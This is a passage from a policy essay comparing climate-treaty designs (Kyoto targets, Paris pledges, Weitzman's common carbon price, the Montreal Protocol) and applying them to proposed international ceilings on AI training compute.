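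A comparison creates pressure only if someone uses it. Falkner expects pressure from other governments at the five-yearly reviews, and from campaigners, journalists, parliaments and courts. Groups such as Climate Action Tracker already calculate how far national pledges fall short. But campaigners can do much less under authoritarian governments, and Falkner cites a warning that the scope for independent monitoring is shrinking in the countries that need it most.

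Pressure then has to outweigh the burden of a stronger pledge, and the record is discouraging. The United States rejected Kyoto in 2001 despite worldwide condemnation, and Canada ignored protests when it withdrew. Falkner replies that these governments objected to having others set their targets, and that governments may feel more responsible for targets they choose themselves. He doesn't expect this alone to override domestic interests. Pressure from inside the country may work better. Keohane and Oppenheimer describe climate politics as a "two-level game", in which negotiations abroad and coalitions at home affect each other, and a pledge gives domestic groups something to hold their government to.

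Finally, stronger pledges have to turn into action that other countries can see. In a laboratory game that Held and Roger discuss, review made players promise more but had little effect on what they contributed. Falkner warns that trust may weaken, and ambition with it, if reviews keep revealing broken promises.

### Support with conditions

Keohane and Oppenheimer think pledge and review can work, but only if governments clearly expect one another to upgrade their pledges regularly and are transparent enough for others to monitor their compliance. They add that the most committed countries may have to punish those that make no serious pledge or break the one they made. Publics in rich countries must also be willing to pay for cuts at home and for help to poorer countries.

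Punishment is the hardest of these to arrange. In trade, a country that breaks the rules can lose the benefits its partners gave it, and the partners' own exporters will support the retaliation. No one can withhold a stable climate from a single country. A government that answered a broken pledge by emitting more would harm everyone, so it would have to use trade or financial sanctions. These have costs at home and can widen the conflict.

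If the conditions fail, Keohane and Oppenheimer foresee what they call a low-level equilibrium, in which rich countries and large emerging economies carry on much as before and use the agreement to protect their reputations. Rich countries would also pretend to pay poorer countries for emissions cuts that the poorer countries only pretend to make.

### Promising what would have happened anyway

The main objection to self-set pledges is that they may change nothing. A government that already expects its emissions to fall by 10 per cent can pledge exactly that, report honestly and pass every review, because the experts check it only against its own pledge. Vague wording makes this easier, because nobody can say what would count as failure. Held and Roger describe some Copenhagen pledges as little more than business as usual. Keohane and Oppenheimer found that the Paris pledges varied widely,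 and considered Russia's neither ambitious nor specific.

Bodansky agrees that the Copenhagen pledges were inadequate, but replies that critics must show that a Kyoto-style agreement would do better. He argues that if binding reciprocal targets made countries more ambitious, governments should have been offering larger cuts on condition that others joined in. The European Union promised to raise its cut from 20 to 30 per cent as part of a global deal, but he saw little sign of such offers elsewhere. He adds that international regimes often start weak and grow stronger, as the European human rights system and the trade regime did.

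The reply is a strong argument against anyone who wants Kyoto with more members, but it is a weaker defence of pledges because it shows only that one alternative was unavailable in 2011. The comparison with trade is also imperfect, since the trade regime grew through a kind of reciprocity that is hard to apply to the climate.

Critics of self-set pledges cannot easily show that a pledge is empty, because no one observes what the country would have done without it. In 2016 Keohane and Oppenheimer called China's promise to peak its emissions by 2030 "not a difficult target", since many observers believed emissions had already peaked in 2014. But Chinese emissions began rising again in 2017. Well-informed outsiders had misjudged what China would do anyway, and reviewers who tried to screen out empty pledges would make similar mistakes.

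### Proposals for a Paris-style agreement on AI

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, last updated in February 2025, applies the participation argument to AI. It suggests that the countries contributing most to AI risk may stay out of a binding treaty, as the United States stayed out of Kyoto, and credits Paris with attracting more members by letting each country set its own targets. It gives this approach only lukewarm support, warning that countries may set weak goals and may avoid criticising one another for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. It also suggests that China and the United States may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate, because they see AI as a strategic contest. According to the article, most experts who compare the two fields would prefer an expert body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change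 to a treaty. The article doesn't specify what countries would pledge or who would review the pledges.

Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* supports this approach more strongly. It proposes a framework of voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, regular updates and reliable measurement, open to broad participation and more flexible than a traditional treaty. It puts more weight on verification than the Paris model does and suggests drawing on experience with non-proliferation, because AI's output is hard to verify and capabilities spread easily once they exist as software.

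Governments could present such pledges at meetings they already hold. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* compares the series of AI summits with the yearly climate conferences. The UN's new dialogue on AI governance has a wider membership. All 193 member states took part in its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, and it will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

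Meetings that close together would suit AI better than the five-year Paris cycle. Suppose better methods every year halve the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. After five years, an unrevised ceiling on training compute would permit models that would have needed 32 times as much computation when the country made its pledge. The learning argument applies with some force here, since governments can't know how fast methods will improve.

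Empty pledges would be at least as serious a problem. If country P pledged that no company on its territory would use more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, the pledge would matter a great deal if its companies were planning runs of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but would change nothing if their largest planned run was 7 × 10²⁵. Reviewers could tell the difference only if they knew the companies' plans. The companies would have commercial reasons to keep those plans secret, and P's government might have military reasons to help them do so.

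## The case for one common rule for all

Each government has an interest in making its own number lenient, whether governments divide a total or set their own pledges. Supporters of a common rule want governments to negotiate a single number for all of them, such as a minimum price on carbon emissions. If a government argues for a lenient number, it is then also arguing to let all the others do less.

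Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, developed this argument for climate policy. His *Internalizing the Climate Externality* (2015) proposes a binding minimum carbon price for all countries. Each government would keep the revenue and could reach the minimum with a tax, a market in emission permits, or both.

In *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman (2016) rejects Kyoto's approach because every country has its own quota to bargain over, and Paris's because countries face no penalty for weak or broken pledges. He asks readers to imagine that the US government had fought acid rain by letting power plants choose their own sulphur limits, with no penalty for exceeding them. He thinks everyone would have called the idea crazy, though he grants that Paris is much better than no agreement.

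### Why a government would vote for a higher price

Suppose there are four identical countries, and a tonne of emissions from any of them does 10 dollars of harm to each of the four. Firms make every cut that costs less than the carbon price, and a price of p dollars leads each country to cut p million tonnes, which costs it p²/2 million dollars.

If one country adopts the price alone, it gains 10p − p²/2 million dollars. If all four adopt it, together they cut four times as much, and each gains 40p − p²/2 million dollars.

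| Carbon price | Gain to a country that adopts it alone (million dollars) | Gain to each country if all four adopt it (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 | 350 |
| $20 | 0 | 600 |
| $40 | −400 | 800 |
| $60 | −1,200 | 600 |

A government that sets only its own price will stop at 10 dollars, because cutting another tonne would cost more than the harm that tonne would do to the country. All four governments reason this way, so each gains 350 million dollars. In a vote on a common price, each would choose 40 dollars and gain 800 million. Its own extra cuts are still expensive, but the common price also brings three times as many cuts by others. Forty dollars is also the harm a tonne does to all four countries combined, which economists call the social cost of carbon.

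Weitzman calls this effect a "countervailing force" against self-interest. National caps lack it, because a country that negotiates a looser cap saves money without loosening other countries' caps.

The effect also holds if the countries differ. Suppose a tonne does 4 dollars of harm to one country, 8 to a second, 12 to a third and 16 to a fourth. Each would set a price equal to its own harm if acting alone, but they would vote for common prices of 16, 32, 48 and 64 dollars respectively. Even the country harmed least would vote for 16 dollars, the highest price any country would set alone.

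To settle such disagreements, Weitzman imagines a World Climate Assembly that chooses the price by majority, with votes weighted by population. He concludes that this price would probably be close to the social cost of carbon. He admits that no such body exists and calls the idea that governments would submit to one "truly a heroic assumption". UN climate talks run on consensus, which gives almost every country a veto. He expects governments to give up their veto only if ordinary people come to feel that a catastrophe is near.

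### "I will if you will"

The physicist David MacKay and the economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft made a related proposal in *Price carbon: I will if you will*, published in *Nature* in October 2015, shortly before the Paris conference. Each country would commit to a common carbon price on condition that the others did the same, and rich countries would pay into a fund to encourage poorer ones to join.

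Countries can make such a promise without submitting to a majority. *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) analyses a version in which each participant proposes a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal binds them all. No country has to do more than it proposed, so an ambitious proposal is safe. If the country with the lowest proposal offers more, the others have to do more as well. Schmidt and Ockenfels also tested the rule in the laboratory, where it did better than separate commitments.

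For the four unequal countries, this rule gives a price of 16 dollars and cuts of 64 million tonnes, compared with 40 million if each country sets its own price. But the least worried country gains only 128 million dollars under the common price, compared with 152 million under self-set prices, because the others would then make most of the cuts. Together, the other three gain 712 million more under the common price than under self-set prices, so they could easily pay the least worried country the 24 million it loses.

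Weitzman accepts that payments from a "green fund" may be necessary. He expects them to be smaller than the payments between countries under tradable national caps, because a fund would only cover the extra cost of the cuts, while a country that buys permits pays the full market price for each tonne. Still, governments would have to agree on a payment for each country, which brings back some of the bargaining that a single number was meant to avoid. He also says he can't prove that one price is easier to negotiate than many quotas, and calls the claim a plausible conjecture. His main evidence is the breakdown of Kyoto, which had other problems besides the number of its quotas.

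### A common rule needs a reason to join

If one of the four identical countries leaves the agreement, the remaining three will choose a price of 30 dollars, because each member's cut is now matched by only two others. The country that left will go back to 10 dollars. It gains 950 million dollars, compared with 800 million as a member, while the other three's gains fall to 550 million each. Schmidt and Ockenfels also recognise that the more an agreement gets its members to do, the more a country can gain by staying out.

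The economist Scott Barrett built his theory of environmental treaties around this problem, most fully in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He argues that because no world government can force states to take part, a treaty has to be self-enforcing. Each member must be better off inside the treaty than outside it, and any punishment in the treaty must be one that the other members would want to carry out.

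Trade restrictions can meet both conditions. In the example, the country would stay if leaving cost it more than 150 million dollars in lost trade. A ban on trade with outsiders does little when a treaty has only a few members, but it costs outsiders more with each country that joins. Once enough countries have joined, the rest have good reason to join too. Members also have a reason to apply the ban, since it stops production from moving to countries without limits.

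### The Montreal Protocol

Barrett's main example of a treaty that gave countries such a reason is the Montreal Protocol. The main chemicals it limited were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Three features of the treaty encouraged countries to join.

- *Trade measures.* From 1990, members banned imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty. The treaty also provided for bans on exports to those countries and on imports of products such as refrigerators that contained the chemicals. An outsider that could show it was meeting the treaty's limits was exempt.
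- *A grace period.* Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could delay their obligations by ten years. Rich countries had to end nearly all CFC production and use by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.
- *A fund.* In 1990, when China and India were still outside, rich countries agreed to pay the extra costs that developing countries would face in switching to substitutes. The fund started with 160 million dollars for three years, plus up to 80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

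Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol. The effect of the trade measures is difficult to separate from that of the money, because hesitant countries faced both at once. The protocol's task was also easier than a climate treaty's. A few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were being developed, and the American government estimated that the United States would gain from phasing out CFCs even if it acted alone.

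The Montreal Protocol's rule was only partly common at first. Rich countries measured their first cuts from their own 1986 levels, so a country that had used twice as much per person as another could go on using twice as much. Their limits became identical only with the later phase-out, because a ban means zero for everyone. There is no such obvious level for a carbon price or a ceiling on AI training.

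### Proposed ceilings on AI training

Most proposed AI treaties would apply one common rule to all countries. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposals published since 2023 set a threshold for the compute used to train a single model and regulate or ban anything above it. They don't set national totals, because they are meant to prevent anyone from building a model too capable to control. That danger depends more on the largest single training run than on the sum of all runs, whereas warming depends on total emissions.

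A common ceiling also avoids two difficulties with national compute budgets. Under the formula for P, Q and R, adding a fourth country reduced everyone's share, whereas a common ceiling stays the same when a new member joins. The same ceiling also applies to a run whether it is counted against the country where the company has its headquarters or the one with the data centre, as long as both have joined.

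Weitzman's logic partly applies to AI. A government that votes for a lower ceiling gives up its own larger models but also stops its rivals from building theirs. However, the burden falls very unevenly, because a ceiling barely restricts a country that had no prospect of reaching it, whereas a carbon price costs every country something.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four proposals. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs; *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors; and Anthony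 Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. The table below also includes an older draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The table's last column shows how long the 20,000 chips from the earlier example would take to reach each ceiling.

| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Regulation, monitoring or licensing above (FLOP) | Time to reach the ban with 20,000 chips |
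|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | 35 hours |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 35 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No separate threshold | Two weeks |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Four years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Four years |

The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. The 100-day run of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need a licence under *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre's plan and would be illegal under the other three plans.

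Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they consider it far worse to set the limit too high than too low. Their ceiling is below the compute used to train some models that already existed in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They also want a margin for better methods. They use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a thousandfold difference between ceilings equals about six years of progress.

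The proposals therefore have to keep their ceilings up to date. Miotti's draft has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient, so that the ceiling stays effective for longer. Under any of these methods, governments would have to reconsider the right number repeatedly.

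Even the unit for measuring computation is open to negotiation. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues use the higher of two figures, the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used. Like an exemption from a carbon price, a favorable definition could help one country's developers even if the headline number stayed the same for everyone.

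Some proposals make an exception for a shared project. *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, would allow work above the ceiling only inside one secure multinational laboratory, called MAGIC. In effect, countries could exceed the limit only together.

### What the proposals offer countries that are behind

A government with no leading AI company might join simply because it wants others to stop. It may still ask what it would get in return for giving up the chance to catch up and opening its data centres to inspectors.

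Scher and colleagues give the most detailed answer, which resembles Montreal's trade measures. Sales of AI chips between members would be approved by default, while sales to outsiders would be refused by default. They describe the right to own and make chips as a positive incentive to join. Members could keep running existing AI models, and the treaty would allow for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The countries on its governing council, initially the United States and China, would fund the regular budget.

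The threat to withhold chips is credible because few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. The threat would have less effect on China, which is developing its own supply chain. Countries outside the agreement could also rent chips in member countries over the internet, unless members stopped this too.

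The other plans offer less, or offer it less precisely.

- Miotti's 2023 draft commits the parties to work "in good-faith" towards spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world. It does not specify any amount or recipient.
- The MAGIC laboratory in *Taking control* could give smaller countries a part in research they could not afford alone, depending on who ran it and who received the results.
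- Aguirre would leave countries free to develop what he calls Tool AI, systems that are useful without being both highly general and able to act on their own. The countries best placed to build these tools are mostly the ones already ahead.
- The main mechanisms that Al Ramiah and colleagues set out restrict or track hardware, for example through chip registries, export controls and production limits. They are designed to make violations difficult, and do little to make membership attractive.

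Scholefield and colleagues describe another option, closer to Montreal's ban on products. An international organisation would certify countries that met its safety standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both took part, an uncertified country could lose access to the two largest sources of AI.

### The objection that equal ceilings freeze unequal positions

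The same rule can affect countries very differently if their starting conditions differ. A carbon price of 40 dollars takes a larger share of income from a poor household than from a rich one. Weitzman suggests that people may see a single price as fair because everyone makes the same effort on the last tonne they cut, but a government with many poor citizens can reply that the effort isn't the same for them.

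Suppose P, Q and R agree on a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP per AI training run. With its current compute, P could train seven models a year at the ceiling and Q could train two. R uses only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year in total, so it couldn't train one.

The simplest reply to the objection is that the ceiling stops P from pulling further ahead of R. P has to give up its next, larger model, while R loses an option it might never have been able to afford.

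This reply is weaker if P can keep models trained before the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above their ceiling in mid-2025. Their draft would let owners continue to run these models and train them a little further, up to 10²³ FLOP. R could not train a comparable model from scratch, so P's lead would last as long as the treaty did. Miotti's 2023 draft avoids this by banning the development, possession and use of models above the ceiling. That would make the three countries more equal, but P would have to switch off its best systems, which makes it much harder to persuade the country that matters most to join.

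The draft by Scher and colleagues could also preserve inequalities in chipmaking and decision-making power. It would ban research into more efficient AI chips, and a country could import chipmaking machines only if every member of the governing council agreed. Each council member could veto changes to the rules. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, while other countries could make suggestions. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, one of the models for the draft, similarly recognises five states as nuclear powers and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. India has never signed it and calls it discriminatory. Yet nearly every other country has joined, so an unequal treaty can attract wide membership if its members value the protection it gives them.

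### Access, shared benefits and phased duties

If R's hospitals and firms could use P's permitted models on the same terms as P's own hospitals and firms, R would lose less by staying behind P in AI development. But P's government or companies could later raise the price or withdraw the service, so R would want the treaty to guarantee access. A right to buy chips would give R more independence, provided it could pay for them.

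Money or a share of the benefits could help with that. The Montreal Protocol's fund had a definite list of costs to cover, such as refitting a refrigerator factory, and a budget to pay them. An AI fund could pay for inspections, computing time and trained staff, but it would be much harder to calculate what a country had lost by not developing more advanced AI. Scholefield and colleagues note that leading countries might also support sharing AI technology because it could win them customers abroad.

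The Montreal Protocol's phased duties are harder to copy. Its ten-year delay did limited damage to the ozone layer because the countries that received it used small amounts of the chemicals. A similar delay could defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to prevent even one dangerous model, because developers could move their largest training runs to countries still allowed to exceed the ceiling. The ceiling would have to apply everywhere from the start, but other obligations could wait. For example, poorer countries might have several years to set up their own inspection agencies. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would give every country 120 days to register its larger groups of chips and bring them into declared facilities.

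A common rule can also have several levels. In 2021, staff at the International Monetary Fund proposed minimum carbon prices for 2030 of 75 dollars a tonne in advanced economies, 50 in richer emerging economies such as China, and 25 in poorer ones such as India. Three numbers are still easier to negotiate than nearly two hundred, but governments would have to assign countries to groups, as they did when they drew up Annex I.

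## Why climate diplomacy moved from Kyoto to Paris

When negotiators began work on the Kyoto Protocol in 1995, uniform cuts, formulas and self-set pledges all had supporters. The European Union, the United States and the G77, the main coalition of developing countries, wanted every industrialised country to cut emissions by the same percentage. Norway, Japan, France, Brazil and others wanted cuts that depended on national indicators. Hungary and some partners suggested that industrialised countries hold their emissions steady and then each announce its own further cut.

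Governments adopted none of these proposals unchanged. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge 2000) follows them through each draft of the treaty. Depledge witnessed the talks, and their chairman, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, reviewed her text, so her account is well informed but probably close to his view of events.

### How the formulas dropped out

Norway proposed its three-indicator formula in November 1996. France followed in December with a plan under which industrialised countries' emissions per person would converge by 2100. Under the French plan, according to Ringius and colleagues, a country emitting 3 tonnes of carbon per person in 2000 would have cut its emissions by 5 per cent over the next decade, and a country emitting 6 tonnes by about 11 per cent. Japan suggested that each country choose between a cap on emissions per person and a percentage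 cut, then switched in October 1997 to its plan for a 5 per cent cut with discounts. Brazil wanted to divide the burden according to how much each country's past emissions had contributed to warming. Dutch researchers who reworked Brazil's calculation in 1998 found that it overstated the industrialised countries' share.

By the summer of 1997, supporters of equal cuts had merged their proposals into one text. Supporters of formulas couldn't do the same, so the draft listed their proposals one after another. In October the Swiss delegation got them to agree on common wording, but the wording included every indicator anyone had suggested and said only that governments should take them into account "as appropriate". The Swiss tried again at Kyoto in December, but the list stayed the same. Estrada had said in the summer that the only differentiation he could envisage was letting countries negotiate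 their own targets.

Equal cuts lost support too. In March 1997 the EU announced that it would divide its 15 per cent cut unequally among its own members, while still asking other industrialised countries to accept the same percentage cut as each other. Australia responded by proposing targets ranging from a 30 per cent cut to a 40 per cent increase, about the same range as in the EU's internal deal. When the Kyoto conference opened, the United States said it could accept different targets if the differences were "carefully bounded".

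### Numbers handed in at the podium

On 8 December 1997, three days before the talks ended, Estrada gave governments until three o'clock the next afternoon to send him their emissions targets. He and the UN secretariat had already drafted a list, which ministers saw informally over lunch. No new official figures arrived by the deadline, so he circulated his own list that evening. He based it on earlier offers, what he had heard of countries' latest positions, and his wish for the strongest possible result. The 8 per cent cut he listed for the EU, for example, was roughly halfway between the EU's own offer of 15 per cent and the American offer of no cut.

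Several delegations, including their ministers, then came to see him about their figures. His next draft left the column of targets blank. Near the end of the final session he invited the industrialised countries to bring their numbers to the podium, and the secretariat put them into the table. Delegates adopted the table without debate, though Iceland commented that its target was unattainable and Luxembourg requested a footnote.

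| Party | Its own proposal | Estrada's list | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | −15% | −8% | −8% |
| United States | 0% | −5% | −7% |
| Canada | −3% | −5% | −6% |
| Japan | −5% or less, by formula | −4.5% | −6% |
| New Zealand | −5% | 0% | 0% |
| Russia | 0% | −5% | 0% |
| Norway | A formula, with no figure | +5% | +1% |
| Australia | No official figure | +5% | +8% |

The proposals don't all cover the same gases, so the first column is only a rough guide. All but nine parties ended up with the number on Estrada's list. Australia, Hungary, Poland, Russia and Ukraine took weaker targets than he had suggested, while Canada, Japan, Norway and the United States took stronger ones.

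The collective target was set after the national ones, whereas a formula would have required setting it first. Estrada's list added up to a cut of about 5 per cent. He raised the figure to 6 when the Americans hinted that they might do more, and went back to 5 after Russia and Ukraine settled on zero.

Depledge calls the result, in effect, "a form of pledging", which is accurate as long as one adds that governments pledged under pressure. The United States, Canada and Japan all accepted deeper cuts than they had proposed, within the same few days and knowing roughly what the others would accept. A government that writes its pledge at home, months before the conference, faces much less pressure.

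### How close the formulas came

Torvanger and Godal ranked allocation proposals by how closely they resembled the Kyoto targets, using resemblance as a measure of political feasibility. Japan's second proposal came closest, followed by France's and then Norway's. An equal percentage cut came fourth, ahead of a division by ability to pay.

The ranking gives some idea of which formulas would have required a drastic change from what governments were prepared to accept in 1997, but it can't show that negotiators used a formula. Japan's proposal would have capped every country's cut at 5 per cent and allowed no increases, yet Japan accepted a 6 per cent cut, and Australia, Iceland and Norway were all allowed increases. With so many proposals, one was bound to come closest to the agreed targets, whatever the negotiators had done.

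Kyoto's targets are also an odd standard for judging whether a formula is feasible. The United States, the largest emitter at the time, never ratified the protocol, so a formula that matched the Kyoto targets exactly would have given it a limit that it went on to reject.

### The trouble with "top-down"

Many people nevertheless came to see Kyoto's targets as imposed on governments. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the protocol was "purely aspirational, top-down" and "out of the air" (openparliament.ca). The description still appears in teaching material. The Harvard case study *Bad COP and Not Much "Hopenhagen"* (Dannecker, Kessler and Giannone, 2023) attributes the American refusal to ratify partly to targets "set from above".

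In *The "top-down" Kyoto Protocol?*, Depledge (2022) argues that calling Kyoto "top-down" is misleading "to the point of caricature". She attributes the mistake partly to writers confusing how countries got their targets with the substance of those targets. She also blames a wider tendency to discredit Kyoto, and a deliberate effort to stress its differences from the Paris Agreement to make Paris look more legitimate. She would abandon the labels "top-down" and "bottom-up".

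The events at the podium strongly support her point about process, but the label fits the treaty's substance better. Bodansky and Diringer (2014), in *Evolution of the International Climate Effort*, write that Kyoto was "not purely top down", because nobody derived the targets from an agreed emissions goal. But they add that it gave countries little freedom over the kind of commitment they made. Each had to accept a fixed limit covering its whole economy and the same basket of six gases, with common accounting rules. Governments still won some exceptions. Japan, for instance, wanted a later base year for three industrial gases and Norway wanted to keep 1990, so the treaty lets each country choose between 1990 and 1995 for those gases.

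President George W. Bush complained in 2001 that the Kyoto targets were "arbitrary and not based upon science". They were arbitrary because governments had set them by bargaining rather than by scientific calculation, and American negotiators had submitted the American target.

### The Senate's condition and the American exit

The US Senate objected to the treaty's basic structure before the Kyoto conference. In 1995 governments had agreed that the talks would introduce no new commitments for developing countries. In July 1997 the Senate resolved, 95 to 0, that the United States should not sign any agreement with new limits for Annex I countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. The resolution, sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel, also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, according to Voteview's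 *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*.

The resolution was non-binding, as an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997) noted, but it made the Senate's position clear to the negotiators. Byrd (1998), in *Global Climate Change*, told the Senate that six senators, including Hagel and John Kerry, had joined the American delegation at Kyoto. The delegation still accepted a treaty that plainly failed to meet the resolution's conditions. Delegates had also dropped a draft article on voluntary commitments by developing countries, which might have helped the administration make its case to the senators. President Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate.

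Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, calling it "fundamentally flawed" and a threat to American jobs. It could still take effect without the United States because of the threshold Estrada had chosen at Kyoto. The protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including Annex I countries with 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Japan and Canada had wanted 75 per cent, which would have given the United States a veto. Estrada had insisted on a footnote warning ministers that one country could block the treaty at that level.

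Without the United States, the protocol needed Russia's ratification to take effect. *Politicization Conflicts in Global Climate Governance* (Allan, 2025) describes how the EU used Russia's wish to join the World Trade Organization as leverage. Governments had also made the targets more flexible at a 2001 meeting in Bonn to keep the support of Japan, Canada and Australia, according to *A short history of the successes and failures of the international climate change negotiations*. Russia ratified, and Kyoto took effect in February 2005, though Australia did not ratify until December 2007.

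### From Bali to Paris

Kyoto's first targets ran only to 2012, so governments had to decide what would follow. The EU wanted either an extended Kyoto or a new treaty much like it, with binding limits for the United States, China, India and other large economies. At Bali in 2007, the United States agreed to join talks on a new agreement after South Africa and other developing countries accepted that others would measure and verify their efforts. Governments held two parallel sets of talks. One covered further Kyoto targets for rich countries, and the other covered action by everyone else, as well as money and technology.

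The two sets of talks were supposed to finish at Copenhagen in December 2009, with more than 100 heads of government due to attend. On the second day, a newspaper published a draft that the Danish hosts had prepared with a small group of countries. Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who spoke for the G77, said the draft robbed developing countries of "their just and equitable and fair share of the atmospheric space". Leaders of a small set of countries later negotiated a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord, which most delegates first saw at about three in the morning, during the closing session. Venezuela, Bolivia and others objected, so the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

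Under the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, each developed country would choose its own emissions target and each developing country its own actions. The next year's conference at Cancún made this approach part of the official UN process. More than 90 countries, including all the major economies, made quantified pledges. The pledges used different base years and methods, and Bodansky and Diringer found that together they fell well short of the cuts needed to keep warming below 2°C.

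Meanwhile, Canada left Kyoto, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused new targets for its second period. The countries that accepted them produced only 14 per cent of global emissions. Japan had met its first target, partly by buying credits abroad, as *EMF 35 JMIP study for Japan’s long-term climate and energy policy* recounts. It announced its refusal at Cancún, a few months before the Fukushima nuclear accident, so the accident can't have been the cause. After the accident, Japan did weaken its separate pledge for 2020 emissions, from 25 per cent below 1990 levels to 3.8 per cent below 2005 levels.

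At Durban in 2011, governments agreed to negotiate a new treaty or other agreement with legal force, "applicable to all", by 2015. Two years later, in Warsaw, they asked each country to prepare an "intended nationally determined contribution", without settling its legal status. In November 2014, China and the United States jointly announced their intended targets. At Lima that December, governments listed the information that countries could include with their pledges, such as the base year and why they considered the pledge fair. They dropped plans for a formal review of individual pledges before the Paris conference. Most of the pledges were therefore already public when ministers reached Paris, and the final negotiations were about the rules that would apply to them.

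The 1992 convention already contained a form of pledge and review, along with a non-binding aim that developed countries return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Governments decided in 1995 that this was inadequate, and soon afterwards agreed to make the next targets binding. The move to Paris was thus partly a return to an earlier approach, and any cause that was equally strong throughout the 1990s and 2000s can't explain both the adoption of binding targets and the later move away from them.

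### American constitutional limits

A US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one even when all 100 vote. If this was the main reason for the shift, legal force should have changed most, since that is what brings in the Senate. It did change a great deal. US negotiators also continued to resist binding targets after the White House changed parties, even though Barack Obama wanted a climate deal far more than Bush did. *The “top-down” Kyoto Protocol?* notes the irony that supporters called Paris new, although Obama could accept it by executive action only because it contained no commitments beyond those of the 1992 convention.

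The US Senate's two-thirds requirement for ratifying treaties explains less about what other countries did. Canada and Australia have no comparable rule, yet Canada ratified Kyoto and withdrew under a later government, and Australia stayed out for a decade. Japan and Russia turned down second-period targets for reasons that had little to do with that requirement. Even in the United States, a president who disliked the treaty rejected it before the Senate voted on it.

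The Senate's rules also can't explain why countries should choose their own numbers, since a non-binding agreement could have assigned every country a number by formula. The two-thirds rule wasn't the only difficulty in 1997 either, since the Byrd–Hagel resolution would have passed under any voting rule. The exemption for developing countries and the fear of economic harm united the senators.

### The growth of countries outside Annex I

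In 1992 governments could divide the world into rich and poor countries without leaving out most of the emissions. That became harder as China, India and others grew. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006. Around the same time, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation that supported binding targets, described Kyoto's division of countries as an inheritance from the Cold War and even colonial times. It said shifts in economic power had made the division increasingly questionable.

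If this account is right, rich countries should have become less willing to accept targets as their share of emissions fell, and should have insisted that any new agreement cover every country. Both happened, at roughly the expected times. The account is also the best explanation for the words "applicable to all" in the Durban decision.

Emissions growth outside Annex I doesn't explain the Senate vote so well. China's emissions were still far below America's in 1997, although senators may have been thinking about the future. The larger problem is that governments could have responded to this growth by adding countries to the list and giving them binding targets, as the EU proposed. But at Copenhagen the United States and four large emerging economies (Brazil, South Africa, India and China) opposed a single legal framework, according to *Regaining momentum for international climate policy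 beyond Copenhagen* (2010). Growth made other countries more eager to impose limits on the emerging economies, but it also gave those economies the power to refuse them.

Estrada foresaw part of this problem. His October 1997 draft put the targets in an "attachment" that could expand automatically when new countries took on commitments. It would also have used the proposed indicators, such as income and emissions per person, to set targets for newcomers. So a formula nearly entered the treaty as a rule for later members, even though governments wouldn't apply one to themselves. Delegates feared that an attachment might let other governments change their commitments without their explicit consent, and the idea disappeared. When China's emissions rose, the treaty had no procedure for bringing the country in except another negotiation.

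### Deadlock over fairness

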